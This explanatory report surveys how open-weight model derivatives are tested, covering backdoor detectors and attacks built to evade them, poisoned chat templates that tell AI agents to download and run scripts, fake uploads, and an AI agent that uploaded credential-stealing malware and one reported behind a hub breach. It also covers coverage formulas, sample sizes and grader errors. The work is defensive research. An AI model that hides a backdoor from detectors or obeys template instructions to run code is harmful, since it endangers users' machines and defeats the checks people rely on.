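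Khilar's method compares a fine-tune's weights with its parent's, without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly the changed weights respond to each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, then compares the result with a few clean fine-tunes of the same parent. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which were small (a few hundred million parameters), the top-ranked candidate was part of the real trigger. The method also found the trigger in 12 of 14 models whose makers had tried to evade it by leaving the layers it reads unchanged, and in 10 of 12 whose makers had also disguised this. Two other attacks defeated it completely. In one, Khilar trained the models to keep the method's score low, and their backdoors still worked every time.

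Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, combined several checks in one scanner and tested it on 22 models. The scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models correctly. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", but it gave all 17 clean models the same label.

Other detectors work while the model is running. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command an agent issues before it takes effect. Cui and colleagues tried an existing detector, BadActs, which looks for unusual internal activity as a model processes a prompt.

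| Detector | What it needs | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model | 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar's weight comparison | The model, its parent and about five clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 small models | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Tanveer's scanner | The model, and ideally its parent | 4 of 5 models | None of 17 clean models labelled backdoored, but all labelled suspicious |
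| Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor | The agent's commands | 100% of malicious commands | 1.73% of legitimate commands |
| BadActs, as tested by Cui and colleagues | The model's internal activity | 99% of prompts with the trigger | 10% of clean prompts |

The first three rows count models and the last two count commands or prompts, so the rates aren't comparable. The monitor caught every malicious command, but those commands were all identical, so the result doesn't show whether it would catch others. At its false-alarm rate, an agent that issues 500 legitimate commands a day would set off about nine false alarms daily.

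For a hub, even a low false-alarm rate is a problem because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose ten of 100,000 fine-tunes have a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would flag about nine backdoored models and 1,000 clean ones. If the scanner also outputs a likely trigger phrase, the flagged models are easier to check, because a program can enter the phrase and test whether the model's behaviour changes.

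Results on small models may not hold for larger ones. Khilar cites research on detecting poisoned adapters from their weights, in which accuracy fell from perfect for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 for a 7-billion-parameter one (0.5 is chance). Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, after a multi-year US intelligence research programme. Searching for the trigger worked better on large models but took much more computing. They also found that nobody can yet be sure a backdoor has been completely removed, so the safest response to finding one is to stop using the model.

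Backdoors triggered by a subject or an attitude are even harder to detect, because there is no fixed phrase to recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained several models with such backdoors, including one that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. They found only weak evidence of the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner depends on. Their method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then ranks prompts by how much the two models still differ. Prompts close to the trigger's subject tend to rank high, but a person has to interpret the ranking.

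Researchers made all the backdoored models in these tests, so the studies don't show how common backdoors are among public derivatives. Finding out would require scanning a large random sample of those derivatives.

### What file scanning covers

File scanning is far more common than behavioural testing, but a clean scan is no evidence of how a model behaves. Hugging Face scans even hobbyists' fine-tunes with a dozen downloads, while Han and Takahashi's audit, one of the few to test third-party derivatives for safety, covered 19 of them.

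ClamAV, a free antivirus program, detects known malware but misses attacks that use the pickle format. A second scan checks for those by listing the outside functions a pickle file would call and highlighting suspicious ones. Hugging Face maintains the lists of safe and unsafe functions on a "best-effort" basis and warns that the scan isn't foolproof. Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, also covers other formats, such as Keras files.

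Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that Guardian has scanned four million models. That is more than the number of public models on Hugging Face today, so the total must include several versions of some models.

Users should check that a file has passed its scan, because a missing badge can mean the scan is unfinished or has failed, according to Hugging Face's documentation. A warning can also be wrong. JFrog describes a harmless test file that existing scanners marked as unsafe, even though the file was named to indicate that any detection would be a false positive.

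### Malicious models found on Hugging Face

A model's files also include a chat template, a small program that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. An attacker can edit the template to add instructions the user never sees, without changing any weights.

Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that on 26 November 2026, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious GGUF models. All five had poisoned templates, and their makers offered them as "uncensored" models. Together they had 2,428 downloads, though some may have been repeats.

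Two GGUF model files came from an account called Mir2k, which had hidden a Windows program after the weights in each file. The program gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that part of the file, so the models worked normally. The account later changed the templates so that the models would begin their replies with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. One file held a compressed copy of the program that antivirus software doesn't recognise.

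The other three models targeted AI agents. Their templates contained instructions for an agent to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, so the five malicious models amount to about one in 45,000. That is reassuringly rare, but it is a minimum, because the scan could find only methods it was designed to detect, in models still online. Hugging Face disabled the five models after the report, but a copy of one remained on Ollama.

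A tester who loads the weights with the parent's template will miss anything hidden in the derivative's own template. Testers should therefore use the template that comes with the file and compare it with the parent's.

### Impersonating uploads

Other attackers imitate a well-known model or developer. In October 2026, the security company Pluto Security found many fake Qwen2 models that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular contained no model, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*.

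Popularity is poor evidence that an upload is genuine. Claw Times reports that a fake OpenAI repository carrying password-stealing software had 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. The security company HiddenLayer concluded that most of the likes came from automatically created accounts and that the download count may have been inflated too.

AI agents can now publish malicious models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", uploaded by an agent, whose files JFrog found in November 2026 to be stealing credentials. Loading it with "trust_remote_code", a setting that lets a repository run its own Python code, would have started the attack before the program read any weights. The same account later uploaded a second malicious model, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the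 campaign's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

*Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes pages that steer visitors towards password-stealing software. If a page only links to malware on another site, a scan of the page's files won't detect that malware.

A break-in at the hub could put even official releases at risk. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face reported no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

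A few habits would prevent most of these attacks. Users can choose safetensors files over pickle, leave "trust_remote_code" off unless they have read the code, and refuse to run any command that a model prints unprompted. They should also check the account name, since a familiar model name doesn't show who uploaded the file. A matching checksum shows that a download is identical to the published file, and a signed upload shows who published it, but a malicious publisher can provide both.

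## Calculating coverage and dividing the testing effort

Someone who has estimated how much people use each model, and how well a parent's test results hold for its derivatives, can combine the two into one coverage figure for a family of models:

C = Σ dᵢsᵢ / Σ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is how much people use model i. Downloads are the usual stand-in, preferably counted at most once per user per day, as Longpre and colleagues did. The value of sᵢ is 1 if someone has tested model i directly, and otherwise it is the carry-over from the model's tested parent, a number between 0 and 1.

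To measure carry-over, a researcher can set a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and count the derivatives whose results stay that close to the parent's. If 20 of 50 randomly chosen fine-tunes in a model family stay within 5 points of the parent's harmful compliance rate, s for that family's fine-tunes is 0.4, plus or minus about 0.14.

A high C means that a relevant test result exists for most of the use. The result itself may be terrible.

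### A worked example

The model family below and its carry-over values are invented. The family has 10 million downloads, and its developer has tested only the official release.

| Group | Models | Downloads (millions) | s, higher guess | s, lower guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official release | 1 | 5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Quantized copies | 800 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tunes and merges | 4,000 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
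| Refusal-removed models | 200 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Counting models, coverage is one in 5,001, or about 0.02%. Counting downloads, it is 50%, because half of the downloads are of the tested release. With the higher guesses for carry-over it rises to 83%:

C = (5.0 × 1 + 3.0 × 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0) / 10 = 0.83

With the lower guesses, coverage is 69.5%. All four figures describe the same family and the same test, so a coverage figure means little unless its publisher also gives the counting rule and the values of s.

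Quantized copies account for 9 of the 13.5 points between the two guesses, and fine-tunes for the other 4.5. The value of s fell by 0.3 for both, but quantized copies have twice the downloads. For this family, it is therefore most useful to find out how well results hold for quantized copies, even though fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour far more.

Errors in the download figures can matter as much. If automated software made 3 million of the 5 million downloads of the official release, excluding those downloads would lower direct coverage from 50% to 29% and the two estimates with carry-over to 76% and 56%. If a million of the quantized downloads were really of mislabelled copies of fine-tunes, the higher estimate would drop from 83% to about 78%.

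The proportions differ in real model families. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports that the two official versions in the Qwen2.5-3B family have over 80% of its downloads, although the study concerns fine-tunes rather than quantized copies.

### One family, several coverage figures

The value of s depends on the property the test measured. Han and Takahashi's audit of seven third-party derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B shows this, because it measured cyber misuse and general ability as well as the refusal scores described earlier.

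| What the tests measured | Derivatives within 5 points of the official chat model |
|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests and attacks | 4 of 7 |
| Declining to help with cyberattacks | 4 of 7 |
| Answering harmless requests | 5 of 7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 1 of 7 |

The same model could improve on one measure and get worse on another. CyberXP_Agent declined to help with cyberattacks more often than the official model, by 16 points, but scored 10 points lower on knowledge and reasoning. Only the derivative labelled "abliterated" stayed within 5 points of the official model on all four measures. The fractions from these seven hand-picked models are reason enough to calculate coverage separately for each property, but they are not estimates of s for public fine-tunes in general.

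In the invented family, the results might look like this:

| Property | Quantized copies | Fine-tunes and merges | Refusal-removed models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 83% |
| Dangerous capability | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 93.5% |
| Absence of malicious files | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Removing refusals changes what a model will do much more than what it knows, so a capability result can hold for a refusal-removed model when a refusal result does not, provided refusals did not distort the capability test. A scan of the official file gives no information about a file someone else uploaded, so s is 0 throughout the last row. Hugging Face's automatic scans raise that coverage to nearly 100%, but only for the kinds of attack they can detect.

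These differences affect what a tester should spend the next hour on. People who work on AI safety have argued for three different priorities: the flagship, its most popular derivatives, and the applications that people build with either.

### Testing flagships

A flaw in a flagship model can reach every model made from it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that when many applications are built on a few parent models, shared flaws can make those applications fail in the same way. A tester who finds such a flaw before release can keep thousands of developers from copying it into their own models.

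Flagship tests also help show how much harm a family of models could do. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells closed models, proposed that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, must be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He doesn't discuss derivatives, but a fine-tune of a highly capable model is usually highly capable too, so such a rule would need to specify whether each fine-tune counts as a new model.

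The UK's AI Security Institute already chooses which models to test by capability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model when it was released. They performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Testing a hundred hobbyists' fine-tunes would not have revealed this lag, which defenders can use to estimate how long they have to prepare.

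Cost is another reason to concentrate capability tests. One run through the institute's simulated corporate network can use 100 million tokens, which cost about $46 for GLM-5.2 at advertised prices. Ten runs would cost about $460, and ten runs on each of 4,000 fine-tunes of a similar size would cost about $1.8 million.

Wallace and colleagues point out, though, that further training can raise a flagship's score, so the score is not a true ceiling. AISI also acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to get their best performance.

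Public fine-tunes can score far higher than their parent models. Kahana and colleagues tested over 2,000 models from four families on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the best fine-tune got 96.0% of the mathematics problems right, compared with 83.2% for the popular official model. In the Mistral 7B family, the score rose from 40.6% to 80.7%. These are the best of hundreds of models, so luck may explain some of the smaller gains in the study, but not gains this large. Training on problems similar to the test's may explain part of these larger gains.

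Most fine-tunes were worse than the official models. A Llama fine-tune picked at random averaged 60.1% on the combined test, while the best official version scored 71.3%. The parent's score therefore overestimates a typical fine-tune's ability and can badly underestimate the best one's. A capability test should therefore include specialist training as well as the removal of refusals, although these results don't show that hobbyists can achieve similar gains in biology or hacking, where good training data are harder to get.

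Developers rarely go that far. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family used all four evaluation approaches they checked for, and most used none. Flagship models get most of the attention, but many still lack the tests that would reveal the most about their derivatives.

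To find out how much flagship testing could achieve, a researcher could take 100 failures found in derivatives and run the same prompts on the parent models. If 80 of the failures also occurred in the parents, earlier testing of flagships could have caught those 80, but if only 10 did, the makers of the derivatives introduced the other 90.

### Testing popular derivatives

Toh and Jain argue that with each generation of derivatives, the models people use differ more from the one the developer evaluated, so safety reasoning should cover all the models downstream. They propose restricting access to the most capable weights. That would not affect the derivatives already in use, and somebody still has to decide whether to trust them.

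Han and Takahashi write for organisations that want to use someone else's fine-tune and must decide whether to ship, withhold or repair it, often without knowing how its maker trained it. The average safety of similar models is little help, because fine-tunes of the same parent can differ so much. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also recommends technical monitoring of derivatives on public hubs.

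A tester can't assume that popular models are already well documented. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face for terms related to safety and governance. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these terms a card contained. Many safety sections only warned that the model might produce harmful content, without describing a test or an observed failure.

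The coverage formula can help to choose among derivatives. Testing model i raises C by:

dᵢ(1 − sᵢ) / Σ d

In the invented family, testing a quantized copy with 300,000 downloads and a carry-over of 0.9 would add 0.3 percentage points of coverage. Testing a fine-tune with 100,000 downloads and a carry-over of 0.4 would add 0.6 points, so it should be tested first despite having a third of the downloads. An average fine-tune has only 375 downloads and would add about 0.002 points. Dividing each gain by the hours the test takes gives a ranking of which models to test first.

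The formula ranks refusal-removed models too high. It puts them near the top because their s for refusal is 0, but a tester already knows roughly how they will respond to harmful requests. Spending an hour confirming this would raise the coverage figure, but the tester would learn almost nothing from it.

Rankings by downloads also miss unpopular models that behave unusually badly. Kahana and colleagues faced a similar problem when they looked for unusually good models, since over 90% of the best had no documentation of what they were good at. They tested in stages. Their search first gives every model the same few questions, typically between five and 25. It then keeps the best 100 and gives them more questions, discarding the weakest after each round until one is left. With an average of 50 questions per model, compared with 2,500 in a full test, the search picked a model that ranked between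 about second and fourth in its family.

A safety tester could reverse the search and keep the models that comply most. If the tester sent the same ten harmful requests to all 4,000 fine-tunes in the invented family, a model that complies 60% of the time would almost certainly comply at least once. One that complies 10% of the time would have a 35% chance of refusing all ten, so this first round would catch severe failures but miss many moderate ones. Ten requests take little time, but the tester still has to download and load every model. At 16 gigabytes each, 4,000 full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model total 64 terabytes.

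A search for the worst models also gives a biased picture of the rest, so estimating s requires a separate random sample. That sample can also show how useful it is to test derivatives. If nearly all fine-tunes stay close to their parents, further tests will find little. If they vary widely, especially the most used ones, testing them one by one would be justified.

### Testing deployed applications

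In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. They therefore reject the assumption behind most model testing, that testers can judge safety from the model alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing. A phishing email may only ask the reader to follow a link before a deadline. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model never receives, so a model could refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too. A benchmark of openly harmful requests can't measure this kind of misuse in a flagship or a derivative. They therefore want most defences outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

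McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. By analogy, a hospital that builds a triage assistant on a fine-tune needs to know what happens when a patient leaves out a symptom or a nurse is too busy to check the advice, and a harmful compliance rate doesn't measure either.

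Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument is weaker for problems such as bias. They accept that models should refuse to produce content that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. They also think it makes sense to study models where people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either in general. Much of this is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

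One example in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is now dated. They wrote that information about pathogens was easy to find online and that the hard parts of making a biological weapon were practical, such as obtaining materials and growing cultures. Wallace and colleagues later found that models did very well on tests of unwritten laboratory knowledge, so capability tests of the model itself are more informative about this risk than they were in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor support such tests as an early warning of what attackers can do, but object to using them to certify a model as safe.

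The main practical drawback of testing applications is that the results are specific to each one. Testing one company's customer-service agent reveals little about another company's, even if both run the same fine-tune, because the instructions, tools and human checks differ. Outsiders cannot test the many private uses of models on laptops at all.

Incident reports would be the best evidence on whether testing should prioritize applications. An investigator could check whether testing the model alone would have predicted each incident. If most of the harm came from ordinary-looking requests, missing human checks or excessive permissions, more model tests would have prevented little of it.

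### Dividing the hours for each kind of risk

The formula gives every download the same weight, whether a failure would mean an insulting reply or help with a pathogen, so the same gain in coverage can matter much more for one risk than for another. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* describes a proposal for judging whether an evaluation's burden, such as its computing costs and the work it requires from developers, is proportionate to the risk it assesses. Testers can apply the same standard when dividing their time.

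For **refusal**, popular fine-tunes and merges should get most of the testing hours, because the flagship's results carry over to some much better than to others, and an automated benchmark takes little enough effort to run on many models. A random sample of quantized copies should be tested first, since they make up a large share of downloads and an error about them would affect many users. The flagship also needs a thorough test because every comparison depends on it. Applications need a separate check if they use their own system prompt or filters, since either can change what the user sees.

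Testing for **dangerous capability** calls for the opposite division, with most of the time spent on the flagship in its most capable altered form. These tests are expensive and need to be repeated. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, so a tester who stopped after two or three would probably have missed it. Testers can use the flagship's result for most derivatives, except those whose makers added specialist training, a more capable second parent or new tools. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly tells developers to re-test the affected parts after a material change in training data, methods or tools.

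It also suggests matching the testing effort to the model's capability, with the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones and a simplified evaluation for those well below them. By that standard, 4,000 fine-tunes of an old 8-billion-parameter model need hardly any capability testing, even if they need a lot of refusal testing.

**Security** testers have to divide their time among several problems. Machines Against Humanity's *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI* points out that a correctly signed file can contain a backdoored model, that vulnerable software can load a well-behaved model, and that a safely loaded model can have too much authority over tools. Automatic scanners can check every file, so people can work on the other problems. Searching for backdoors is most worthwhile in popular derivatives from makers with no track record, particularly derivatives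 that companies run as agents.

The remaining security hours are best spent on the application, because its permissions limit the damage that a missed backdoor can do. An assistant that only drafts text can mislead its reader, but an agent with the company's passwords and permission to send messages can leak the passwords before anyone reads its output. The agent's owner should therefore test what it can reach, even if the model has passed every other check.

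## Testing a derivative against its parent

A derivative's harmful compliance rate is hard to interpret without its parent's. If a derivative carries out 9% of the harmful requests in a test, fine-tuning may have weakened its refusals, or the parent may comply just as often. Testers therefore run both models on the same requests and measure the difference. If the parent is itself an untested fine-tune, they should also run the most recent ancestor that someone has tested, usually the official chat model.

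### The procedure

1. Choose the models. Testers sort the candidates by type of change (quantization, fine-tuning, merging or refusal removal) and take the most used models of each type. They then add a random sample of the others, because popular models can't show how unpopular ones behave. If none of 50 randomly chosen models fails, the failure rate among the rest is probably below 6%.

2. Confirm the parent. Testers can do this by comparing a few weight matrices, as described earlier.

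3. Run both models with the same prompts, chat template, system prompt and sampling settings, on the same machine. The machine can matter, because Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that an unaltered model's results differed by up to about 3 points between rented servers. Testers then repeat the test with users' default settings, including the derivative's own template and the quantized file that most people download. Identical conditions show the effect of the new weights, while default settings show what users will get.

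4. Score harmful compliance, over-refusal and general ability together. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, harmful compliance and over-refusal were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), so a model that refuses many harmless requests may still carry out harmful ones. A test of general ability can reveal that fine-tuning has damaged the whole model.

5. Compare the results, then accept, repair or reject the derivative. Testers should set their limits beforehand, such as a rise of at most 3 points in harmful compliance, so that they aren't tempted to fit the limits to the results. They should also keep every reply, in case a better grader becomes available.

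### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the parent complies with 2% of harmful requests and the tester wants to detect a rise to 5%. The number of prompts for each model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009, or about 585 prompts per model.

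| Parent's rate | Derivative's rate | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | About 100 |
| 2% | 5% | About 585 |
| 2% | 3% | About 3,800 |
| 20% | 23% | About 2,900 |

The formula treats the two sets of replies as unrelated, but both models answer the same prompts, so the tester can compare them prompt by prompt. If the derivative complies with every request its parent complies with, plus another 3% of the requests, about 260 prompts are enough to detect the difference. Asking each prompt several times and averaging the results also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the two techniques together can detect differences several times smaller.

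Rewording a question adds less information than writing a new one. Kaplan used six versions of most questions, and the similarity among answers to these versions as much as tripled the variance of some comparisons. With triple the variance, a tester would need about 1,750 prompts instead of 585. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can calculate sample sizes and account for related questions.

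Small tests can miss large changes. With 35 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, Kaplan could not reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points. A tester who finds no difference should report how large a difference the test could have missed.

At the 5% level, testing 1,000 derivatives would produce about 50 false alarms even if none had changed. Retesting those 50 on new prompts would leave two or three. But a model with a real rise would then have to fail both tests to be detected, and if each test has an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the chance of failing both is only 64% (0.8 × 0.8). The parent also needs several runs, because an unusually low score in a single run would make every derivative look worse.

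### The cost of testing 1,000 derivatives

The computing cost is modest for small models. The estimate below rests on assumed prices and speeds, which vary widely.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | 8 billion parameters at 16 bits |
| Prompts | 600 harmful, 600 harmless, 800 on general ability |
| Runs | 2, one under identical conditions and one with default settings |
| Average reply | 300 tokens |
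| Speed when answering many prompts at once | 2,000 tokens per second |
| Downloading and loading | 10 minutes |
| Grading by three judge models | 10 minutes |
| Rented graphics card | $2 per hour |

Each derivative produces 4,000 replies, or 1.2 million tokens, in 10 minutes. With loading and grading, the test takes half an hour and costs $1. Testing 1,000 derivatives would take 500 hours of computing and cost about $1,000. It would produce 4 million replies, fewer than the 7.1 million Al Hasan and Biswas collected for their audit.

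If the models reason before answering and average 3,000 tokens per reply, the cost rises to about $4,000. Adapters are cheaper to test because the tester can load the parent once and run many adapters on it.

Staff time would probably cost more than computing. If someone spends 15 minutes on each derivative to confirm its parent, check its template and read some replies, 1,000 derivatives take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks.

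### How a test can mislead

Fine-tuning can leave a model unable to hold a normal conversation, which can lead automated graders to misjudge its replies. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small chat models and sent them 1,840 unsafe prompts. Meta's grading model, Llama Guard 3, judged 27.0% of the original Qwen3-4B's replies harmful. For the most accurate version trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the figure was 48.7%. But models trained on ARC often answered unsafe prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

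A grader that looks only for harmful content can mistake incoherent replies for evidence of safety. A one-letter reply is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model would refuse the request. The same model might choose a harmful answer if a user rewrote the request as a multiple-choice question, a format that can get past refusals, according to research that Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite.

The researchers recommend always measuring the perplexity of the replies, which is high for incoherent text. A tester can then read the replies with the highest perplexity and report incoherence separately. The researchers also argue that safety studies should compare the versions people would deploy, usually those that perform best on the intended task. For a published derivative, this means testing it on the task its maker advertises as well as on general ability.

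Automated judges also disagree about coherent replies. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, two judges agreed closely on over-refusal (r = 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.36). Han and Takahashi found that a repair could show an average safety gain when a majority of three judges scored the replies, but a loss when one judge scored the same replies. Judges are better at recognising violent content than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). A derivative that gives financial advice therefore needs some expert grading.

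Kaplan argues that a judge's errors matter less in a comparison, because they cancel out if the judge makes the same errors on both models. This is right if the two models write similarly. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges become less reliable on models other than the one they were checked on, and the single-letter replies show that fine-tuning can cause this problem. Testers can check for it by grading a hundred replies from each model by hand and comparing the judge's error rates on the two models.

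A fine-tuned model's refusal rate can differ sharply between benchmarks. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) used their SafeTune software library to fine-tune four chat models on up to five subjects each. Average refusal fell in 15 of the 16 results. A medical fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench.

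General benchmarks can also miss the failure that matters most for a particular use. When Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate for general harmful requests fell by only 4 points. But in tests of fair lending, the share of replies that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify decisions rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

Kaplan tested every model twice to measure how much scores vary by chance. On 180 questions about self-interest, the two results typically differed by about 3 points, so a gap that small between a parent and its derivative would mean little. When the judge graded 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Most of the randomness therefore came from the models, and adding questions would reduce it more than making the judge more consistent. Adding questions would not correct for a judge that makes the same mistake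 every time.

**Familiar prompts.** A derivative's maker may have trained it to refuse the exact requests in a public benchmark, so testers should add some unpublished prompts. If the derivative does much worse on these than on the public ones but its parent doesn't, the public score probably makes the derivative look safer than it is.

New prompts in the same style may not be enough. Kaplan cites research in which a model given further safety training on chat prompts seemed well behaved in chat but still misbehaved as an agent. A derivative that will use tools therefore needs tests with tools.

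### Reasoning can hide a change

A model that reasons before answering can pass a test it would fail with reasoning switched off. Kaplan showed this by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. One test measured self-interest, for example by checking whether the model declined access or resources its task didn't require. Another counted harmful answers to new medical questions.

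The table gives the percentage-point change in well-behaved answers on the self-interest test, compared with a model trained only on correct advice. It also gives the share of harmful medical answers.

| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
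| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

In a separate run with the 75% model, allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop on the self-interest test from 21 points to 5, hiding most of the change. This may be because the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly.

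The experiment covers only one reasoning model, and Kaplan harmed it deliberately. But users often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time, so testers should run reasoning models with reasoning on and off, even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. With reasoning off, the model trained only on correct medical advice had a refusal rate on harmful requests 31 points lower than the original's. With reasoning on, the drop was 9 points, which could be due to chance.

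A single average score can also hide a change. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score of the model trained entirely on harmful advice fell by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Testers should report each kind of behaviour separately.

### Cheaper ways to screen derivatives

Testers with thousands of candidates can study the weights to decide quickly which models to examine first, without running a full test on each. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the parent's weights from the fine-tune's and looks for the main patterns in the difference. These patterns correlate strongly with newly learned behaviours, and finding them takes no training data. However, the method requires the right parent and doesn't measure how often the model will comply with a harmful request.

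Measurements of internal activity are sensitive but produce false alarms. In Kaplan's experiment, a measure of power-seeking rose steadily with the harmful share of the training data, even when reasoning kept the change from showing in the answers. But training on correct advice alone moved the measure about twice as far as adding harmful answers then did. A tester who flagged every large change would flag many harmless fine-tunes. Kaplan could correct for this by training a matching model on harmless data, which is rarely possible with someone else's derivative.

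Internal measurements can also miss real losses, as Han and Takahashi's results for Sushi-Coder showed.

A third option is an AI agent that investigates each model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested such an agent on eight deliberately harmful and five harmless fine-tunes of OpenAI models. The agent could read the training data, question both the original and the fine-tune, and run a benchmark. With all its tools, it detected harmful fine-tuning in 56.2% of audits at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With only a standard benchmark, it did so in 19.4%.

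These rates are imprecise because a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models. At that false-alarm rate, one set of tools that lacked only the ability to run code had a detection rate of just 4.2%.

The agent would also have less information on a public hub, because many makers don't publish their training data, which was its most useful single source. When it could only question the two models, it detected 1.4%. Egler and colleagues also found it hard to classify benign fine-tuning that had accidentally weakened safety, a common problem among public derivatives.

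Screening can therefore help testers decide which derivatives to test first, but a clean result is no reason to skip the test.

### Repairing a derivative

The choice of repair depends on what the repairer can access. Seth and colleagues divide the methods in SafeTune into four groups:

- **Patching the weights** takes seconds, but requires the fine-tune and matching reference models.
- **Retraining with safeguards** takes hours and requires the original training data, so it is mainly an option for the derivative's maker.
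- **Unlearning** trains the finished model to stop giving harmful answers. It requires examples of what the model should stop doing and what it should keep doing.
- **Steering** changes the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights alone.

*HyperSafe* (2026) also leaves the weights unchanged. It adds a small network that scores each prompt and triggers a refusal for harmful ones. This suits a company that controls its own server, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the network out.

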